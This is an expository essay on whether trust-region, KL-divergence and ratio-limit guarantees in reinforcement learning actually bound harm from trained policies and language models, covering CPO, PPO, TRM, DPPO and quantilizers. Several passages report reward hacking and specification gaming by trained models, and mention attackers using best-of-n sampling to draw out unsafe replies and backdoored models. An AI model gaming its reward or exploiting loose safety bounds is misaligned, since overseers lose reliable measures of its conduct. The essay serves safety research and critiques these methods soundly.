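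Schulman and colleagues also capped the average KL divergence across states instead of the maximum, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. An average can hide a large change in a rare state. Suppose a state comes up 1% of the time and the old policy always brakes in it. A new policy could brake only 37% of the time in that state, behave identically everywhere else, and have an average divergence of 0.01 nats. They compared the two kinds of constraint and found similar effects, but the maximum was tractable only on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. CPO's theorem later closed this gap, since it needs only the average, but the excess it allows shrinks only with the square root of $\delta$.

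The last change was to replace the exact advantages that the theorems assume with estimates. Developers estimate advantages from a batch of simulated runs, usually using a second neural network, the value network, which predicts the return from each state. CPO also replaces the reward and cost surrogates with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, solves that simpler problem, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. A policy can pass this check and still exceed the true cost limit. Schulman and colleagues note that Kakade and Langford had allowed for errors in the advantages and that the same argument would work for TRPO. That would add an error term to the bound, but developers would still need to know how large a neural network's errors can be.

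Achiam and colleagues expected these approximations to cause problems and added two safeguards. If an update leaves the policy over the limit and the next constrained problem has no solution, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. They also trained a small network to predict whether the robot was about to enter an unsafe state, and in most of their experiments they added its prediction to the cost, so that the algorithm worked to a stricter limit than the real one. Engineers would call this a safety factor, and it isn't derived from the theorem.

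CPO did well in its first tests. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point-mass, four-legged robot and humanoid to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, and also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept costs close to the limit in every task, even without the failure predictor. Adding the predictor almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. They compared CPO with a Lagrangian method, which penalizes cost, raising the penalty while the policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under. That method usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way.

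### Safety Gym

Two years later, the comparison gave the opposite result. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to do a job without touching hazards. Achiam had been the lead author of the CPO paper. The 18 environments combine three robots, three jobs and two levels of danger, and the layout changes at the start of every episode so that a robot can't memorise a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds in each environment.

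Ray and colleagues ran PPO, a popular successor to TRPO, with no information about costs, and reported scores relative to its results. A violation score of 0 means the policy met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did.

| Algorithm | Handles the cost limit? | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | no | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | yes, with a worst-case bound | 0.78 | 0.593 |
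| PPO-Lagrangian | yes, without such a bound | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | yes, without such a bound | 0.33 | 0.018 |

CPO roughly halved TRPO's violations but was still far over the limit, while the two Lagrangian methods nearly met it. Ray and colleagues called the result surprising and attributed it to CPO's approximation errors, in environments that they inferred were harder than the earlier ones. The Lagrangian methods also use approximations. One plausible reason they did better is that their penalty weight keeps rising for as long as measured violations exceed the limit, whatever the cause. CPO recalculates its penalty weight from scratch at each update, using estimates that may be wrong in the same direction each time.

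The Lagrangian methods gave up most of the reward for safety, earning a quarter to a third as much as PPO. With the four-legged robot, which is the hardest to control, they earned almost nothing, so they were safe mainly because they achieved very little. CPO earned about half of PPO's reward with that robot and had a violation score of 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's.

This comparison is an imperfect test of CPO. Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor, which had been CPO's main protection against approximation errors. They tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results might not show any algorithm at its best. They also ran only three seeds per environment and measured the plain sum of costs over an episode, whereas the theorem bounds the discounted sum. Still, a developer who picked CPO for its guarantee would have ended up with a less safe robot than one who picked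 either Lagrangian method.

None of this contradicted the theorem. The bound allows an excess of 1,400 when the highest possible cost is 100, so it is consistent with anything a robot might do, and it does not apply when its premises fail. It is also useless as evidence, because with the same $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_C$, the formula gives the same excess for a policy that keeps to its limit as for one that ignores it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

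In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) wrote that Safety Gym had shown the limits of CPO and prompted a change of direction. The next project was a more stable Lagrangian method based on the feedback controllers used in industrial machinery. Achiam also warned that although the benchmark can show whether a training method is well designed, its hazards are crude, and it can't show whether a system is safe enough to deploy.

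### Why PPO works

PPO is much more widely used than TRPO, but its connection to the theorems is even looser. For each action in the data, it computes the ratio of the new policy's probability of that action to the old policy's, rather than measuring KL divergence. The objective rewards moving this ratio up or down, but gives no further reward once that movement takes the ratio outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. This is called clipping, and it is meant to keep the new policy inside a trust region without TRPO's heavy computation.

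*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether clipping keeps the ratio within its range by training simulated robots and recording the largest ratio throughout training. With PPO, the largest ratio repeatedly went outside the range. Every ratio starts at 1, where clipping has no effect, so clipping doesn't limit the size of the first step. Once an action's ratio has overshot the range, that action no longer contributes to the gradient, so nothing pulls the ratio back. The average KL divergence stayed small for both PPO and TRPO.

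Engstrom and colleagues then asked why PPO earns more reward than TRPO. The standard PPO program contains a number of details that its paper barely mentions, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They tested both algorithms with and without these details, training at least 80 robots for each estimate:

| Simulated robot | TRPO | TRPO with the details | PPO without the details | PPO |
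|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

For all three robots, the details made more difference than the choice of algorithm. On the humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO. A version of PPO with no clipping but with well-chosen details did about as well as ordinary PPO on the humanoid and somewhat worse on the other two.

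In a search for the TRPO settings that earned the most reward, the best values of $\delta$ were between 0.04 and 0.13, well above the 0.01 used in the original paper. At 0.07, the setting chosen for the humanoid, the return could fall by as much as about 3,700 on the scale of 0 to 100 under CPO's Proposition 1. Tuning for reward had moved $\delta$ away from the values at which the theorem could guarantee anything.

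Wang and colleagues think the main reason for PPO's success is the accuracy of its value network, not clipping. They took vanilla policy gradient, an older algorithm with no trust region, and changed only how many times it updates the value network before collecting new data. With 50 or more updates instead of one, it matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two. PPO's reward fell late in training on two of the five, so its improvement was not monotonic. In a separate test on the hopper, two algorithms that stayed within PPO's ratio limit earned less reward than standard PPO, which exceeded the limit.

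The finding implies that performance depends mostly on how well the value network estimates advantages, but the theorems assume the advantages are known exactly. On this account, clipping helps indirectly. PPO trains the policy and value networks in the same loop, and clipping slows changes to the policy while the value network catches up. Wang and colleagues tested only simulated robots and do not claim that the result carries over to language models.

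They also cite *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), which found experimentally that these algorithms do not behave as the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues offer one reason why improving the surrogate might not improve the true reward. The theory relies on the two having the same slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. In many robot tasks, though, a tiny change to the policy can send the robot down a completely different path. The graph of the true reward is then so jagged that it may not have a slope at the old policy.

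### The case for trust regions

Defenders of trust regions can concede all of this and still argue that the methods work in practice. Schulman and colleagues claimed only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement", with little tuning, despite its departures from the theory. In their experiments, TRPO learned to move a simulated hopper and walker forward, while a similar method that fixed the penalty instead of the KL divergence failed at both tasks, even with the best step size from a sweep. Achiam and colleagues also wrote that trust-region steps usually give monotonic improvements, which they valued because one bad update can make a neural-network policy collapse. The measurements by Engstrom and colleagues partly support this defence, since both TRPO and PPO kept the average KL divergence small when well tuned.

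The defence is reasonable, but it depends on experiments. "Usually improves" is a claim about how often updates improve the policy on particular tasks, and a developer can test it by comparing the policy before and after each update. A safety case could cite those comparisons. Adding a bound of 1,400 would not strengthen the case, even if the algorithm came from the theory.

Some recent theory drops the connection to TRPO altogether. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, call it "rather heuristic" and treat PPO as ordinary gradient ascent that reuses its data. The first step after collecting new data follows the true gradient, and later steps follow a surrogate gradient that becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They prove that the error is at most a constant times the distance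 moved in the network's parameters. In the simplest version of their analysis, where the gradients are exact, this gives

$$\min |\nabla J|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1) R^2 G^2,$$

where the minimum is over all the steps of training. Here $C$ is the number of times the algorithm collects data, $K$ is the number of steps it takes on each batch, $\eta$ is the step size, $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap to the best possible return, and $R$ and $G$ are constants. More steps on each batch make the first term smaller and the second one larger, which is a fair description of the trade-off that PPO's users face.

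This is a more faithful account of PPO than the TRPO bound, but it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small at some point in training, meaning that small changes to the policy no longer help much. It does not imply that every update improves the policy or that the final policy is good, and it does not cover costs. Its premises include smoothness conditions on the policy and a limit on the bias of the advantage estimates. The smoothness conditions may be hard to reconcile with the jagged rewards that Wang and colleagues describe.

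Other researchers have extended CPO. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds the limit, which is closer to what a safety case needs than a limit on the average cost. Their algorithm, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality. If the cost of a run has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that it exceeds the mean by $\lambda$ or more is at most

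$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

The inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. To guarantee that at most 1% of runs exceed the limit, the algorithm must keep the mean cost about ten standard deviations below it. With a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 2, the mean cost could be at most about 5. This gives the algorithm a large margin for error, much as the failure predictor did for CPO. Tangri and Calliess report that Canary was the only method they tested that reliably met its limit during training in all three environments.

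Their worst-case bound for training has the same weakness as CPO's. The bound on excess average cost contains the factor $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 1,400 at the settings used above, and the bound on the new constraint multiplies that factor by roughly 100 when the target is 1% of runs. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the bounds loosen as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and, like CPO's, omit estimation error. Cantelli's inequality would be much more useful to a safety case than either bound because it applies directly to a finished policy, and developers can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the policy's costs by running it.

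## Do newer trust-region bounds for language models say more?

Trust-region bounds designed for language models are much tighter than the older ones, but they are still vacuous at the settings developers train with. The training methods published alongside them often make training steadier, but the evidence for this comes from experiments rather than from the bounds, and the method that follows the theory most closely did poorly in an outside test.

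### Why longer responses loosen the bound

In most of the training discussed here, a language model gets a single reward between 0 and 1 for the finished response. Developers don't discount this reward, so $\gamma$ is 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the penalty in TRPO's guarantee grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that at $\gamma = 1$ the trust region contains only the old policy.

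Bounds for text therefore use the length of the response, $T$ tokens, in place of the discount factor. They get looser as responses get longer because small differences build up. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being different, a 100-token response has about a 10% chance of containing a change, and a 1,000-token response has about a 63% chance. After the first change, the new model is continuing a text that the old one might never have written, and the surrogate doesn't account for that.

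Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard calculation. A context is the prompt plus the response so far. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' choices of next token in any context, and $\delta$ the largest KL divergence. By position $t$, the contexts can have drifted apart by $(t-1)\alpha$, and the surrogate's error at that position is at most $4\alpha$ times the drift. Over the whole response, the error is at most

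$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 4\alpha \cdot (t-1)\alpha = 2T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 \le T(T-1)\,\delta,$$

where the last step is Pinsker's inequality. With $\delta = 0.0001$, this limit is 0.99 for a response of 100 tokens. For 4,096 tokens, which is several pages of text, it is 1,677, although no update can change the expected reward by more than 1.

### The model that writes and the model that learns

The old policy in these theorems is the model that generated the responses. It should be identical to the model being trained until the first update, but usually it isn't.

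Developers generate responses with software built for speed and calculate updates with different software. The two programs add long lists of numbers in different orders, which affects the result because computers round as they go. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through both kinds of software with identical weights and got different token probabilities.

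The differences can be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide which one the model uses. In an example from Li and colleagues, a token has probability 0.9 in the generating model and 0.001 in the trained one. The KL divergence in that context is at least 5.9 nats, 59,000 times the 0.0001 assumed above.

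The responses used in training also come from older weights, because developers keep their hardware busy by having some machines write responses while others update the model. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on responses from weights about four updates old and another on responses from weights about eight updates old.

Bounds on training updates do not cover changes made by compressing the model afterward. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the channels in the feed-forward layers of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its performance on WebShop, a simulated online shop, nearly collapsed.

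### How tight the new bounds are

Li and colleagues found several ways to tighten the classical bound. Their Pinsker-marginal bound uses the fact that KL divergence adds up from token to token, while total variation grows at most with the square root of KL divergence. After $t-1$ tokens, the contexts have therefore drifted by at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$. When $\delta$ is at most $2/T$, the total error is at most

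$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{3/2}\,\delta.$$

Their mixed bound uses $D$, the total variation distance between the two models' complete responses. A context is the beginning of a response, so the contexts can't differ by more than $D$ either, and the error is at most $4T\alpha D$. Another version uses KL divergence throughout. The table shows their results for 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$. The mixed bounds also assume a KL divergence of 0.01 nats between complete responses, and the last row assumes $\alpha = 0.005$ and $D = 0.05$.

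| Bound | Growth with length | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Classical, with total variation capped at 1 | $T$ | 114 |
| Pinsker-marginal | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Mixed, from KL divergence | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Mixed, from total variation | $T$ | 4.1 |

The paper describes the fall from 1,677 to 4.1 as a 409-fold improvement. A factor of about two comes from the extra information in the last row, since the classical bound would be 839 if it also used $\alpha = 0.005$. Another bound in the paper replaces the largest divergence with the average at each position, which helps when the differences are concentrated in a few places.

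A limit of 4.1 is still vacuous here, because the reward only ranges from 0 to 1. To guarantee an improvement, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1. At these settings it can't predict more than about 0.12, because the complete responses differ by only 0.01 nats. The guarantee therefore allows the reward to fall by about 4. $D$, one of the inputs to the calculation, gives a much tighter limit. If $D$ is 0.05, the expected reward can't rise or fall by more than 0.05.

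Li and colleagues nonetheless claim the "first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses. Their bounds become non-vacuous if the two models are close enough. At 4,096 tokens, the Pinsker-marginal bound falls below 1 when $\delta$ is below about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. But they ran their experiments with limits on $\delta$ such as 0.05, which is about 17,000 times larger. At that limit and length, the bound is about 2,600, even after capping total variation at 1.

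### The masking algorithm and its premise

The algorithm in the paper, Trust Region Masking or TRM, tries to keep training within the limit $\delta$ by throwing away responses:

1. The generating model writes a batch of responses and saves its probabilities for every possible next token at each position.
2. The model in training calculates its own probabilities at the same positions.
3. The algorithm computes the KL divergence at each position and discards any response that exceeds $\delta$ even once.
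4. It updates the model using the remaining responses, but divides by the original number, so the discarded ones count as zero.

Li and colleagues discard the whole response because dropping one bad token from the calculation doesn't bring the two models closer together, and the later tokens still depend on that token.

The theorem, however, requires the divergence to be at most $\delta$ in every context the models could reach, including contexts that never came up in training. Sampling can't prove that. Suppose one response in a million reaches a context where the models differ by 1 nat, and they agree everywhere else. A sample of 30,000 responses has a 97% chance of missing that context. Checking the average wouldn't help, because Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average can imply a limit on the maximum.

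They acknowledge that if the premise is true, no response ever exceeds the limit, so masking removes nothing. Masking removes responses only when the premise is false, and then the bound no longer applies. They still see two uses for the algorithm. It can show that the premise is false, and it steadies training by removing responses that would cause extreme updates. They recommend checking that the algorithm accepts more than 70% of responses, but a single discarded response is enough to refute the premise.

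They also prove a guarantee that doesn't need the premise. It subtracts the share of responses discarded, the distance $D$, and a bound on the error in the accepted responses. That bound grows exponentially with the change allowed in each token's probability. If each token's probability can change by up to 0.1% of its value, the bound is about 55 for a 4,096-token response.

Other researchers drop the premise without replacing it. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, begin with a bound that depends on the largest divergence over all prompts, then use the batch average instead "for tractability", just as TRPO's designers averaged over states.

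### DPPO and its bounds

Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that grows with $T^2$. Their method, DPPO, allows a total variation distance of up to 0.2 per token in most of its large experiments, several of which had responses of up to 16,384 tokens. At those values the penalty is about 21 million. Getting it below 1 would require lowering the 0.2 limit to about 0.00004.

Their second bound avoids the $T^2$. Add up the total variation distances over all the tokens in a response, and call the expected total $S$. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the bound is

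$$\text{change in reward} \ge \text{surrogate} - 4S.$$

The surrogate can never be larger than $2S$, so the right-hand side of this bound can never be positive, and the bound can't guarantee an improvement for any update. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows in one step that the expected reward can't fall by more than $2S$, which is an equal or better limit.

The practical argument for DPPO is much stronger. PPO clips updates based on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which can be a poor measure of how much probability has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although only about one percentage point has moved. If it falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is about 0.81, which is inside PPO's usual range, although 19 percentage points have moved. DPPO uses the amount of probability moved instead, and it blocks only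 updates that push the new model further from the old one.

To test whether this helps, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% accuracy. DPPO did, but methods with no trust region collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. So did a method that measured changes from a recalculated version of the old policy instead of from the probabilities that actually produced the responses.

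They traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates, which had cut a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points on failed responses. Blocking these updates was enough to stabilise training. This is good evidence that large policy changes are dangerous, and it doesn't depend on either bound.

### How the methods performed

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on AIME25, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. They averaged the score over 32 attempts at each problem. With PPO's clipping, the gap between the generating and trained models widened and the score got worse. With TRM, the gap stayed small and the score kept improving, whether they limited the largest divergence in a response to 0.05 or the average to 0.001. Training failed when they doubled either limit and used it alone, but it worked when they applied both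 doubled limits together.

The average limit doesn't give a useful guarantee either. Over 4,096 tokens, 0.001 nats per token adds up to 4.1 nats, and Pinsker's inequality is vacuous at 2 nats or more.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared both versions of TRM with DPPO, their own method CPPO, and GRPO, a variant of PPO that is popular for language models. The scores are average percentages over three years of AIME problems, at each method's best point in training:

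| Method | 8-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| TRM, limit on the maximum | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| TRM, limit on the average | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| DPPO | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| CPPO | 31.11 | 54.79 |

TRM's theorem is about the maximum, but on the larger model the version that limits the maximum scored barely half as high as GRPO. The version that limits the average did well, although its theoretical support is weaker. Response length may partly explain the first version's low score. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, TRM accepts 66% of 4,096-token responses but only 19% of responses four times as long, and the larger model could write up to about 16,000 tokens. Li and colleagues had warned about this bias against long responses and proposed variants to reduce it. Mao and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, so their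 ranking, especially CPPO's place at the top, deserves some caution.

CPPO is stricter about early tokens because a change there affects everything that follows. When Mao and colleagues shuffled the same limits among positions in one experiment, the model did worse. The theory was useful for deciding where to be strict, but much less useful for deciding how strict to be. At the settings for one of their smaller models, with responses of 8,000 tokens, their bound is about 360,000, which is eight times tighter than the equivalent bound with a uniform limit.

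The most recent of these methods, FlashREINFORCE, has a bound that also grows with $T^2$. Like TRM, it discards whole responses, but based on their average divergence. In a long run on a small model, Hu and colleagues reached 33.7% on AIME problems with this rule and 30.6% without it. When they applied the same limit to individual tokens on another model, training collapsed after about 1,200 updates.

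That result seems to conflict with the success of DPPO and CPPO, which both work token by token. The reason may be that Hu and colleagues used a much tighter limit and dropped every token that exceeded it, including those whose updates would have brought the models closer together. They say that implementing their algorithm "needs none of the analysis".

### Higher reward and less harm

The average reward can go up while harmful behaviour gets worse. Suppose the clinics' model misfiles 100 messages in 10,000, all of them routine messages that it marks as urgent. After an update it misfiles only 40, but ten of those are reports of chest pain that it marks as routine. The update has raised the average reward from 0.990 to 0.996 but made the model more dangerous.

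The reward can also be a poor measure of what developers want. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues used DPPO to train a model on scores from a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people will like a response. The score rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but later versions did worse than the step 150 version on AlpacaEval, a separate test of response quality. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to get high scores without giving better answers. A guarantee of monotonic improvement would not have prevented this, because it covers only the reward, which did improve.

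Developers could apply the same theorems to harm by giving a reward of 0 to a harmful response and 1 to any other, but the bound would have to be far tighter. To keep the error below one harmful response in 10,000, with responses of 4,096 tokens, the Pinsker-marginal bound would need $\delta$ to be about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Developers would also have to estimate the surrogate from very few examples of harm. Qi and colleagues collected 4,096 responses at a time in their largest runs. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, about two-thirds of batches of that size contain no harmful responses.

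## Does keeping a model close to a trusted one limit rare harm?

A small KL divergence from a trusted model does little to keep rare harms rare. Limiting how many times likelier any response can become works much better, even when the limit is loose. But that limit also restricts how much the model can improve, and its protection depends on how rarely the trusted model causes harm.

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the one they started with. The reference stays fixed throughout training, unlike in a trust region method. One argument for safety is that if the reference almost never does something terrible, and the trained model stays close to the reference, then the trained model will almost never do it either. *RL, but don't do anything I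 wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the appeal of this idea and then argues against relying on it.

### How much a KL limit allows

Suppose the clinics also want a model to draft replies to patients. They trust an existing version, which recommends a dangerous dose in one reply per million, and they train it further to be more helpful. Let $p$ be the probability that the trusted version gives a dangerous reply, $q$ the same probability for the new version, and $K$ the KL divergence of the new version from the trusted one, measured over complete replies.

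The data-processing inequality, a standard result, states that sorting outcomes into groups can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. If the clinics sort all possible replies into "dangerous" and "not dangerous", the divergence over those two groups is therefore at most $K$:

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le K.$$

The table shows the largest $q$ that satisfies this.

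| KL divergence | If $p$ is one in a million | If $p$ is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |

If the clinics send a million replies a year, a divergence limit of 10 nats allows about 760,000 dangerous ones, and a limit of 0.1 nats still allows about 12,000. Starting from a trusted model that is a thousand times safer barely helps, because the divergence needed to make an event likely grows only logarithmically as the event becomes rarer under the trusted model. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes only $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats. To guarantee at most ten dangerous replies per million, the clinics would have to keep the divergence below about 0.000014 nats.

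No proof that uses only the KL divergence can improve these figures, because a model could reach the limit exactly by multiplying the probability of every dangerous reply by $q/p$ and scaling all the others down by one common factor. Most training doesn't push a model to do this, so the limit is usually far above the true rate.

### Limits on the probability ratio

Suppose the trusted model gives a dangerous reply with probability $p$, and no reply is more than $R$ times as likely under the new model as under the trusted one. Adding up the probabilities of all the dangerous replies shows that the new model gives one with probability at most $Rp$. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

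Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simple way to get such a limit. The trusted model writes $n$ replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A dangerous reply can be picked only if at least one of the $n$ is dangerous. If each reply has probability $p$ of being dangerous, the probability of that is at most $np$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, it is at most 0.1%.

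The KL divergence gives a very different impression of the same procedure. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that it is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

a formula that other researchers had been using as if it were exact. For $n = 1{,}000$ it comes to 5.9 nats. Someone who knew only that figure would have to allow for dangerous replies 48% of the time.

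The 0.1% limit is loose if the reward model's scores don't depend on whether a reply is dangerous, since the true rate would then stay near one in a million. If the reward model scores dangerous replies above all others, the rate gets very close to the limit. Attackers can also use best-of-$n$ to draw out rare dangerous replies, and Beirami and colleagues cite work that breaks models' safeguards this way.

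In one idealised case, training with a KL penalty does limit how much more likely a reply can become than it was under the trusted model. The policy that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the trusted model times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted model would have at most a 2.2% chance. But real training only approximates this policy, and nobody can check the ratio for every possible reply. PPO's clipping doesn't solve this, because even if it always kept each token's ratio below 1.2, a reply of 100 tokens could become up to 83 million times as likely in a single update.

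### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the ratio limit into a general design for AI systems called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by a score that estimates how useful they are, then picks at random from the top 1%, or some other fraction $f$, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

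Let $D(a)$ and $Q(a)$ be the probabilities that the base distribution and the quantilizer give to action $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm it does, which is zero or more. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{f}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer that uses the top 1% therefore does at most 100 times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if nobody knows what $c$ is. If harm is unrelated to the score, this bound is about 100 times too high. It still limits the clinics' dangerous replies to one in 10,000, which a KL limit of 0.01 nats could not do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if nobody has inspected any of the apples.

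Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same bound on harm gets a higher expected score. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) restates the reason. If a strategy makes any action more than $1/f$ times as likely as the trusted model does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the bound would fail. An agent that maximises its score minus a penalty for unlikely actions tends to settle on a single action, as *When to use quantilization* explains, so it has no such guarantee.

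The guarantee requires a base distribution that is already safe, and *Embedded Agency* questions where trusted distributions would come from. A bound of a hundred times the base distribution's rate of harm gives no figure unless that rate is known, and measuring a rate of one in a million takes a great many tests. The score also has to err in only one direction. Carey shows that if an action's hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate the base distribution exactly. Ordinary human decisions might have large harms and large benefits that roughly cancel, and a quantilizer could multiply the harms while losing the benefits.

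The limit can fail completely if it applies to each decision separately. Suppose a disaster requires three choices, each of which the trusted policy makes 1% of the time, independently of the others. The trusted policy would then cause the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions at each step could make all three choices every time. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole plan, but ranking whole plans is much harder than ranking single actions.

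Keeping a model close to a trusted one also limits its performance. If the trusted model would write an excellent reply only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a factor of a billion to produce it reliably, and a factor that large gives no protection against a one-in-a-billion harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting how strongly an agent optimises would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

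Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a pinball player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the flaw in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation of human players in one game, when selection was strictest, but somewhat worse in the other two. The theorem applied only to the pinball game, where imitation did better.

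### Newer ways to enforce a ratio limit

Two recent methods address the question of how large the factor should be and the question of which model to trust.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the ratio limit from data. The user supplies a policy that already meets their risk tolerance, a record of its outcomes, and a new policy that they have optimised but not tested. The method reweights the recorded outcomes to estimate the risk at each possible ratio limit. It starts from the most cautious limit and relaxes it while the estimated risk, plus an allowance for limited data, stays within the tolerance. When the system runs, it rejects some of the new policy's proposals to stay within the chosen limit. The paper proves that this controls the expected loss with finite data if the environment doesn't change. In tests on designing biological molecules,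 moderate risk limits improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't be made.

This replaces a worst-case factor with a measured one, so it can allow much more improvement for the same risk. It works better for a tolerance of a few percent than for one in a million, because a record of 30,000 replies would probably contain no one-in-a-million events to reweight.

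Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider a user who has several models and believes that some are safe but doesn't know which. Their algorithm repeats the following steps up to $R$ times:

1. One of the models, picked at random, writes a response.
2. Every model calculates how likely it would have been to write the same response.
3. The algorithm takes the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities, divides it by the average of all of them, and accepts the response with that probability.

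If the algorithm accepts no response in $R$ rounds, it gives no answer. For any prompt and any definition of "unsafe", its risk of giving an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. For example, suppose three of five models each give an unsafe response once in a million times. With $s = 3$ and $R = 100$, the algorithm's risk is at most one in 10,000, even if the other two models are malicious.

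The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. This happens 0.6% of the time if each round has a 5% chance of acceptance, but 90% of the time if the chance is 0.1%. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree too little for the algorithm to work well. They also expect it to help more against a backdoor planted in one model than against attacks that work on most models at once. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models that seem unsafe for a particular task.

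### When the reference is only an imitation

So far the reference has been the trusted model. Often, though, developers trust the behaviour of people, and the reference is a neural network trained to imitate them. A model kept close to that network may not behave much like the people.

Suppose the clinics' doctors would never recommend a certain dose, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.5% because its training data had too few similar cases to rule it out. A trained model that matches the imitation exactly would also recommend the dose 0.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the imitation would be zero, but its KL divergence from the doctors would be infinite. A ratio limit has the same weakness, because a limit of 100 could let training raise the 0.5% to 50%.

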